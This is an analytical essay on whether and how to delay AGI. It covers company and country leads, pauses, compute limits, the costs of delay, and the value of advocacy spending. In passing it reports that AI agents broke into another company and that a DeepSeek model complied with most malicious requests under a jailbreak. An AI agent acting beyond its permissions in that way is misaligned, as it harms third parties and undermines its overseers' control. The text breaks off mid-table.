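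A pause after AGI exists could do better. In Bostrom's model with a burst of safety progress, the first two months of work on a finished AGI remove about 18 percent of the remaining risk, or 1.8 percentage points in this example, so the lone company would break even. But this holds only if the new leader uses what the old one learned. Otherwise, the extra safety work helps only if the company keeps its lead, which in this example happens one time in ten. A company that expects to lose its lead has a strong reason to publish its safety methods first.

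### How long the leads are

The ranking of the leading American companies depends on the test. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the late-November ratings from Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Google had the top-rated general model with 1,527 points, followed by Meta with 1,512 and Anthropic with 1,507. Under the usual rating formula, users would prefer Google's answer to Anthropic's only about 53 percent of the time. Anthropic ranked ahead of Google and OpenAI in web development.

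In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto nevertheless thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. Votes measure what users like, which may have little to do with how close a company is to AGI, and companies also have unreleased models. Bostrom's estimate that the frontrunner is a few months ahead is still about as good as any.

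The lead over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is easier to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

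Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a much bigger gap on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily train on, than on public ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the present gap between the United States and China, and what it would be if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* considers the effect of tighter chip rules and better protection against copying.

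| Who is behind whom | Lag in months | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model behind closed models | 3 | Raschka |
| Best American open model behind closed models | 6 | Raschka |
| Open behind closed, hacking ability | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed, public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open behind closed, private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
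| China behind the United States | 6–7 | ChinaTalk |
| The same, after tighter controls | up to 9 | Tom's Hardware |
| The same, if China couldn't follow American work | 13–14 | ChinaTalk |

The gaps can change by months within a year. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In September, Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). At those rates, open models would make up their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months.

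By late November the evidence suggested the opposite. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had already dropped from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. A government that plans a six-month pause based on a six-month lead therefore has almost no margin for error.

A slowdown by the leader may also slow its followers. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy efficiency gains that American companies have proven. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. *America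 First* also predicts that a coordinated American slowdown would slow open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation.

If that is right, a pause by American companies alone could delay AGI by more than their measured lead. But a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy, so its speed then depends on its own research. The lead would also disappear at once if a spy copied the paused leader's best model.

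### Are today's leaders more careful?

A change of leader adds risk only if the new leader is less careful than the old one, and it reduces risk if the new leader is more careful.

The leading American AI companies have published safety policies and accepted some outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. The evaluators would check the company's training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. OpenAI then announced that it would also let in independent evaluators.

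Tests also show a difference between countries in how often models comply with malicious requests. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic cites a US government finding that a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is decent evidence about misuse by users, but R1 is an old model, and a model that refuses bad requests can still be misaligned. Open weights make misuse harder to prevent in any country, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

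The leaders' conduct in 2026 is less reassuring. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the summer, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

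The resignations are evidence of trouble at the top two companies, but the value of delay depends on how those companies compare with whoever would replace them. Nobody has comparable testimony from inside the Chinese companies. A company may even be easier to check if its staff feel able to criticise it in public.

Critics also doubt the leaders' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. Open Philanthropy, which helps fund METR, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying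 the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

The suspicion about METR is hard to reconcile with METR's harsh assessment of Anthropic's risk report. As for the complaint about a cartel, rules that keep newcomers out also make a change of leader less likely. That reduces risk if the incumbents are the more careful companies, but otherwise it keeps the wrong companies in the lead.

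Between countries, the comparison also depends on what a winner would do with its power. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If an AI were powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

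### Partial pauses

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Karnofsky feared that campaigning for his ideal global pause might produce something weaker, such as a pause in some countries while researchers moved to others, or a law that restricted releasing models but not training them. Rules with enough loopholes would in effect be voluntary, so the people most worried about the risks would drop out and the least worried would race ahead.

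Delay is worth least when slowing down is voluntary. Even if today's leaders are no more careful than their rivals on average, the ones that choose to stop probably are, so the lead passes to a less careful company.

Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and it didn't restrict hardware or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement, and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

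Amodei wants to regulate all American frontier companies, including unwilling ones, rather than trust them to slow down. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A law that covers every American company would remove the danger of one overtaking another, so only competition from China would limit how much they could slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead.

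Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead over China, which limits the delay, is only about six to nine months. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay would remove 19 percent of the risk and a seven-month delay about 6 percent.

The obvious way to keep a lead through a slowdown is to lengthen it first, but when Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China rests partly on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. If the required lead is based on such fears, no measured lead will ever be large enough.

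*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of the race from the follower's side. Two players weigh the prize for winning against the harm from losing control of AI, which can be larger than the prize. Depending on these values and the gap between them, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

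The newspaper puts Amodei's plan in that last case. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change how bad it thinks one would be. Chip controls could still lengthen the lead and so make overtaking less likely. But Beijing may read them as proof that pacing is being used against China. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

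### Military and secret programmes

Governments may bind their companies to a slowdown but refuse to bind themselves. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to exempt its armed forces from a pause or to continue in secret. The new leader would then be a government programme that outside researchers can't examine, which probably makes the difference in risk between the old and new leaders larger than if both were companies.

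Restraints can push work out of sight, as they have in arms control. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. AI training is even harder to detect. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, but SALT covered missiles, which satellites could count.

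Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare a military race with three alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In their US National Project, the government takes charge of development and races to gain control over AI worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue much as they do now. Under the Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher favour a global halt, which governments prepare for by building the means to monitor and stop AI development. They rate each scenario on four risks, including the risk that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

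| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project scores badly because it must do seven things: stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, build an AI that isn't misaligned, turn its advantage into lasting control, and avoid a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 48 percent. Sabotage requires security that keeps terrorists out but lets rival governments see what is being built, which is hard to balance. Security is also a weakness of Light-Touch, since Barnett and Scher expect rivals to steal the most advanced models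 before companies can protect them.

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, whose institute campaigns for a halt. They compare a halt that works with races that may go wrong, though they call a halt difficult to implement and not a complete strategy. A fairer comparison would include the chance that a halt collapses or turns into one of Karnofsky's partial pauses.

### Limits that bind everyone

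Supporters of an international agreement reply that most of the danger of losing the lead disappears if the limits cover every major developer and inspectors can verify compliance. Known competitors would have to slow down too, so only a secret project could take the lead. The delay could also last longer than anyone's current lead, which would increase its benefit.

Suppose a verified halt lasts five years, and safety work continues to remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. A 10 percent risk would fall to 5.9 percent, a drop of 4.1 percentage points. Suppose also that a secret project would carry a 30 percent risk, because nobody outside could check it. If the project has a 5 percent chance of reaching AGI first, it adds one point of risk, and the halt still lowers the total by about three. If its chance is 30 percent, it adds six points, and the halt does more harm than good.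 The halt breaks even when the chance is about 20 percent. This calculation slightly overstates the halt's benefit, since a secret project that succeeds early also cuts the delay short.

Plan A's inspectors aim to leave no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power hidden. If the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power is about 3.3 years behind them in scale. A secret project would therefore be unlikely to win in the early years of a halt, but its chances would rise later if algorithms keep improving.

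## What compute policy costs and how much delay it buys

Computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to limit, because the chips are expensive and inspectors can count them. The length of the delay depends on how much more computing power AGI needs and how quickly better software makes up for scarce chips.

### From chips to years

Suppose AGI needs *M* times the effective compute of today's best models, meaning the computation spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows by a factor *c* each year and software efficiency by a factor *s*, AGI is

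$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln c + \ln s}$$

years away. For a target of 1,000 times today's effective compute, with computing power growing fourfold a year and software threefold, the wait is about 2.8 years. A policy that halves the growth factor of computing power, from four to two, lengthens the wait to about 3.9 years. It therefore buys about 1.1 years of delay.

This calculation assumes that AGI arrives at a fixed level of effective compute, and that the limit starts today and holds until then. The target of 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how far away AGI is. A target of a million would double both the wait and the delay.

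A more doubtful assumption is that software keeps improving at its old pace when growth in computing power slows. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, software progress slows in proportion. The same policy would then cut the yearly growth factor of software from 3 to 1.7, and the wait would double to 5.6 years.

Current growth is faster than these round numbers. *Trends in AI*, updated by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table keeps the target of 1,000.

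| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in software | Wait without a limit | Delay if software is unaffected | Delay if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, cut to 2 | 3 | 2.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 5, cut to 2.5 | 2 | 3.0 years | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 5, cut to 2.5 | 10 | 1.8 years | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 5, cut to 2.5 | 50 | 1.3 years | 2 months | 11 months |

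There is decent evidence that limiting the scale of training would slow software progress at least somewhat. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT study that compared transformers with LSTMs, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, which suggests that some of the progress depends on scale. However, Epoch AI credits much of the progress to better training data, and notes that models improved over a recent year in which training computation hardly grew.

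Some of the slowdown may come without any policy. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown faster, partly by using a rising share of the world's chips. That share can't rise forever, and when it stops, the growth of these runs has to fall to roughly the rate shown in the table as a government limit.

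### Forecasts of slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows more slowly after about 2028. If the old trend had continued, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that level in 2033. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than under the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown begins.

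These dates are for software tasks, not AGI, and they assume that AIs won't speed up research without more chips. If extra computation brings diminishing returns, which the data weakly support, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Growth in spending has not slowed much so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing still triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples.

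The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. In an online discussion, one of its developers used it to estimate what would happen if computing power for training and experiments stopped growing. With Kokotajlo's settings and no limit on growth, the model predicts automated coding in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If growth stops at the start of 2027, it predicts automated coding in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that.

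Stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 delays automated coding by only one year, to March 2031, because the existing chips keep running and research continues at nearly its old pace for a while. But getting from automated coding to superintelligence then takes four years instead of 16 months, so the limit delays superintelligence by about 3.7 years in total. Nearly three quarters of that delay falls after AI has automated coding, when safety researchers would have the most capable systems to study.

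The nine-year delay is much longer than the formula gives for a complete stop that leaves software progress unaffected. The difference comes from the model's assumption that experiments need chips. Ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, and the developer estimates that growth in this computing power accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. After a stop, software progress therefore slows gradually towards 30 percent of its old rate. Habryka had independently guessed that AI would advance at about a quarter of its present speed without new chips, and the model gives almost exactly that for a stop in 2027.

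### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so this policy has the longest record. The rules have changed several times. In April 2025 the government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and reversed that decision in July. From January 2026 it considered applications to sell the stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers.

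On November 16, 2026, the government tightened the rules again. The new restrictions cover data centres that Chinese companies use to train AI in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

Export restrictions cost Nvidia less than the headline figures suggest. In a single quarter, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and could not deliver $2.5 billion in orders because of the H20 restriction, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. The company warned that it was losing a market that would grow to nearly $50 billion. China once provided up to a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales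 Growth*. But CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the licensed sales that Nvidia gave up in November at $2.4 billion a quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue.

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in sales next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rules mostly hurt Chinese buyers, and some of the chips they would have bought go to the American companies already ahead, which could bring the first AGI slightly closer.

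Smuggling weakens the controls. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted chips with the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. In the largest case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of such shipments and estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of the AI computing power in China.

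Trade records are further evidence of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Megaspeed, an importer that brought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia over four years and may have Chinese owners.

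Even successful smuggling slows the buyer down. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many. If a developer has a fraction *f* of the computing power it would otherwise have, it falls behind by

$$\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln c + \ln s}$$

years. At the current rates of 5 and 10, the higher price sets a Chinese company back by one to two months.

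The shortage of chips is much larger than the price of smuggled ones implies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 it had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI expected 104,000 once another building opened in late December. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has the power of 1.5 million H100s, so Horinger is about 5 percent as large, or 7 percent with the new building. The gap may widen, since Epoch AI projects 141,000 for Horinger in early 2028 and 3.7 million for a site Meta is building.

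By the formula, a developer with 7 percent of its rival's computing power is about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. The two figures are close partly by luck, because companies can train across several sites, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

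Beijing's own policy contributes to the gap, as well as the controls. Around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, had not let the H200s into the mainland. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the waiting chips had more than seven times the computing power of Horinger.

Chinese factories can't soon replace such imports. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. AI chips need this memory. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to ninefold. Together, the two gaps give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei now and 100 times as much in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council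 on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Export controls have probably slowed China, although nobody has measured by how much. They may not have delayed the first AGI at all, because the developers most likely to build it are American. They could still contribute to delay indirectly, because they lengthen the lead that American companies could use for safety work if those companies or their government chose to slow down.

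### Moratoria on data centres

A moratorium on data centres slows the leading AI developers, at least if they can't build elsewhere. In July 2026 New York announced a one-year halt to new data centres, and *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes the industry's fear that other states would follow. The November elections made that more likely, because 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoria, according to *AI Data Centers Took a Beating. A Reckoning May Be Ahead* (Associated Press, 2026). Some 40% of planned American capacity is in states that want a pause, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026).

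Texas matters most, because it accounts for nearly 30 percent of the American capacity due to open in 2028. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new protections for communities. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* quotes an analyst who thinks her victory immediately puts 13 gigawatts of projects at risk. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue. Those with power but without state environmental permits would be delayed by 12 to 18 months, and those with neither power nor permits would go to Louisiana, Oklahoma "or nowhere".

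Suppose all the computing capacity due to open in Texas in 2028 opens a year late, nobody builds a replacement elsewhere, and AI developers end up with 30 percent less computing power. At current rates, the formula gives a delay of about five weeks. If half of all computing power were missing, the delay would be about two months.

Even these figures are probably too high. The 30 percent applies only to new capacity, and developers keep the chips they already have. They can also outbid other users for new ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes most of the rest to other uses. In a shortage, the users who value chips least would lose access first, and a company that thinks it is close to AGI is unlikely to be among them.

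A ban on starting new data centres would also take about two years to affect the supply of computing power, because that is how long a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build. If AGI is 1.8 years away, as in the table's central case, the ban would come too late to delay it.

Other bottlenecks can also make a moratorium redundant. In November the International Energy Agency listed slow grid connections and memory shortages among the constraints on construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that bigger projects take longer and that investors want to see returns before they fund the next one. If a site can't get electricity until 2029, a moratorium that ends in 2028 won't delay it and will cost its owner little.

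Most supporters of these moratoria worry about electricity bills and water. If a moratorium keeps bills down, local residents benefit whether or not it delays AGI. The costs fall on developers, their investors, landowners, and towns that lose tax revenue. AI users also pay if computing becomes more expensive.

### Caps on training and chip production

A cap on the size of training runs lets everyone keep their chips. If governments everywhere capped runs at the size of today's largest, the thousandfold gain needed for AGI would have to come from software alone. With software improving threefold a year, AGI would take 6.3 years instead of 2.8, a delay of 3.5 years. With tenfold improvement a year, it would take 3 years instead of 1.8, a delay of 1.2 years. A cap one-tenth that size would add another 2.1 years in the slower case and one year in the faster one.

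Scher and colleagues propose a much lower cap, at 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many. But software progress is uneven, and a single invention can shorten the delay by years. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well.

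The length of the delay also depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap that would cause a 3.5-year delay if applied worldwide might therefore cause a delay of only half a year if applied only in the United States.

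Companies that train the largest models would bear most of the direct cost. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but a cap would affect only the part spent on large training runs. The company could still use those chips to serve users or run permitted experiments, or it could hold them until the cap ends, which is how an overhang builds up.

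Limits on chip production avoid much of that build-up, but they work slowly. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's chips equal about 13 months of production at the current rate. If factories held output at today's level, the stock would still nearly double in the first year and almost quadruple in three. With tenfold software progress, this freeze would delay AGI by about nine months if AI developers kept their present share of the chips, or about two months if they quadrupled it. A complete halt to production, with shares unchanged, would delay AGI by 1.2 years, the same as the cap.

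Some people expect far more from these limits. In the discussion of Plan A, one supporter of heavy restrictions on chip supply guessed that these alone would often delay AGI by 15 to 30 years. That is plausible only if software progress nearly stops without more chips. Another participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would support the guess. A third expected researchers working with tiny models to find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. In that case, no limit on chips would work for long, and a treaty would have to cover ideas as well.

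### A price per year

Calculating the price of delay requires estimates of both a policy's cost and the delay it causes, and for most of these policies at least one is missing. The costs below are only those to producers and investors. They exclude the benefits of delaying AGI, the benefits of AGI that a delay would postpone, and government spending on enforcement. The accounts of smuggling and lost sales include no figure for that spending.

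This estimate uses Jefferies' forecast of one year's lost sales as the cost of the November export rules. If the rules lengthen China's lag from about six months to nine, each extra year of American lead costs $180–250 billion in sales. This is an upper limit, since Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other buyers. The rules don't delay the first AGI, so there is no price for a year of that delay.

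Estimating the cost of the Texas moratorium takes more guesswork. Horinger cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, so 13 gigawatts would cost roughly $490 billion. If investors would have earned 10 percent a year on that money, a one-year wait would cost them $49 billion. If that wait delays AGI by five weeks, the cost is about $540 billion per year of delay. It would be lower if the investors used the money profitably elsewhere in the meantime, and higher if AI developers found other chips.

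Nvidia's profits are a rough lower limit on what producers would lose if chip production stopped worldwide. They were $65.3 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $260 billion a year. The industry's total investment, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year, would be the wrong measure because companies could spend that money on something else.

| Policy | Duration | Delay of the first AGI | Cost per year of delay |
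|---|---|---|---|
| November export rules | 1 year | none | no price |
| Texas moratorium | 1 year | 5 weeks at most | about $540 billion |
| Chip halt, software grows tenfold a year | 3 years | 1.2 years | about $640 billion |
| Chip halt, software grows threefold a year | 6.3 years | 3.5 years | about $470 billion |
| Chip halt from 2027, AI Futures Model | 12 years | 9 years, to automated coding | about $350 billion |
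| Worldwide cap at today's largest runs | 3 to 6.3 years | 1.2 to 3.5 years | unknown |
| Treaty on chips and research | as long as it holds | up to its full length | unknown |

The chip halt costs less per year of delay when software progress depends more on chips, because each year of lost profits then produces more delay. Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of the cost shown in the table. Owners of existing chips would gain, since scarce chips are worth more, and their customers would pay higher prices.

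A cap probably costs producers less than a halt, because companies can keep buying chips to serve users. Nobody has estimated how many they would buy without the prospect of better models. As drawbacks of their treaty, Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI, the end of America's lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. They don't put a figure on any of these.

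If AGI goes well, the postponed benefits could be much larger than all the costs in the table. Suppose it raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, as in Jones's example. A one-year delay would then leave output about 8 percent lower in every later year. In an economy the size of America's, about $33 trillion, the loss would start at $2.5 trillion a year, four times the highest price in the table. If growth rose only to 3 percent, the loss would start at about $330 billion a year, and chip makers' lost profits would be a large part of the total cost.

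## What advocacy money buys

A campaign for a chip treaty or a ban on superintelligence costs far less than the policy itself, because the donor pays only for staff, advertising and meetings with politicians. To decide whether to give, a donor has to compare the value of a day of delay with the cost of making that delay more likely.

### What a day is worth

A rough estimate on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given sum, puts the value of delaying AGI by one day at about $0.5 billion. It uses a figure from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply. Another $300 million for such charities would save about 30,000 lives, at a cost of $10,000 per life or very roughly $0.50 per day of life. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a day's delay gives each of ten billion people an extra tenth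 of a day of life in expectation. That is a billion days in total, worth $0.5 billion at $0.50 per day. With the actual population of about eight billion, the value is $0.4 billion.

This estimate includes the benefit of postponing a possible catastrophe by a day, but not the benefit of making it less likely. It also leaves out what people lose from the delay if AGI would have gone well. If AGI had a 90 percent chance of going well and would then prevent all deaths, each day of delay would lose an expected 153,000 of the 170,000 people who die daily. But if safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point a year, a day of that work saves an expected 219,000 or so lives.

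The table includes both effects and keeps the price of $0.50 per day of life. The columns differ in how long people can expect to live after a successful AGI.

| Yearly fall in risk | 40 more years | 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.7 billion a day | −$39 billion a day |
| Half a percentage point | $0.1 billion | −$11 billion |
| One percentage point | $0.9 billion | $17 billion |

So the original $0.5 billion could be far too high or too low, and it may have the wrong sign. If AGI prevented only some deaths, the losses from delay would be smaller and more of the values in the table would be positive. All these figures are based on the person-affecting view.

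The price of $0.50 is also much less than people think a day of life is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $685 a day for someone with 40 years left. At that value, the original calculation makes a day's delay worth about $550 billion, more than the world produces in a day. GiveWell's price is more useful to a donor because it reflects what the same money could do elsewhere, but it holds only for limited sums. If donors could buy many days of delay at $0.5 billion each, they would soon run out of money and have to demand more for each dollar.

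### How much a society should spend

Governments have much more to spend. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

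In the model, the danger from AI comes once, after *T* years. Until then, society spends a share *s* of GDP each year on reducing it. The probability of extinction is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right],$$

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk after ten years, with φ and ξ both at one half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or about $5 trillion a year in the United States. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. If it includes as many future people as there are people today, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

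Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the answer to 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if

$$\xi\,T\,W > 1,$$

at least approximately, where *W* is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline *W* is 0.6, so the left side is 3. If money were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. Nobody has measured how effective the money would be, so the model supports large spending only for someone who already thinks that spending works fairly well.

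Jones assumes that AI arrives on schedule, but his model's valuation of life gives a rough value for delaying it. Removing a percentage point of extinction risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. If a year's delay lowers the risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, the benefit is 12 percent of a year's GDP. For the United States, that is about $4 trillion, or $11 billion per day of delay. If the delay also postponed growth of 10 percent a year, the lost output would exceed this benefit within two years.

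### The donor's price

A donor's price per day is the cost of a campaign divided by the expected delay it buys. Suppose $100 million adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a five-year slowdown. The expected delay is 0.001 × 5 years, or 1.8 days, so each day costs about $55 million. Each row of the table changes one input tenfold, except the last two, which change all three.

| Change to the example | Expected delay | Price per day |
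|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 days | $55 million |
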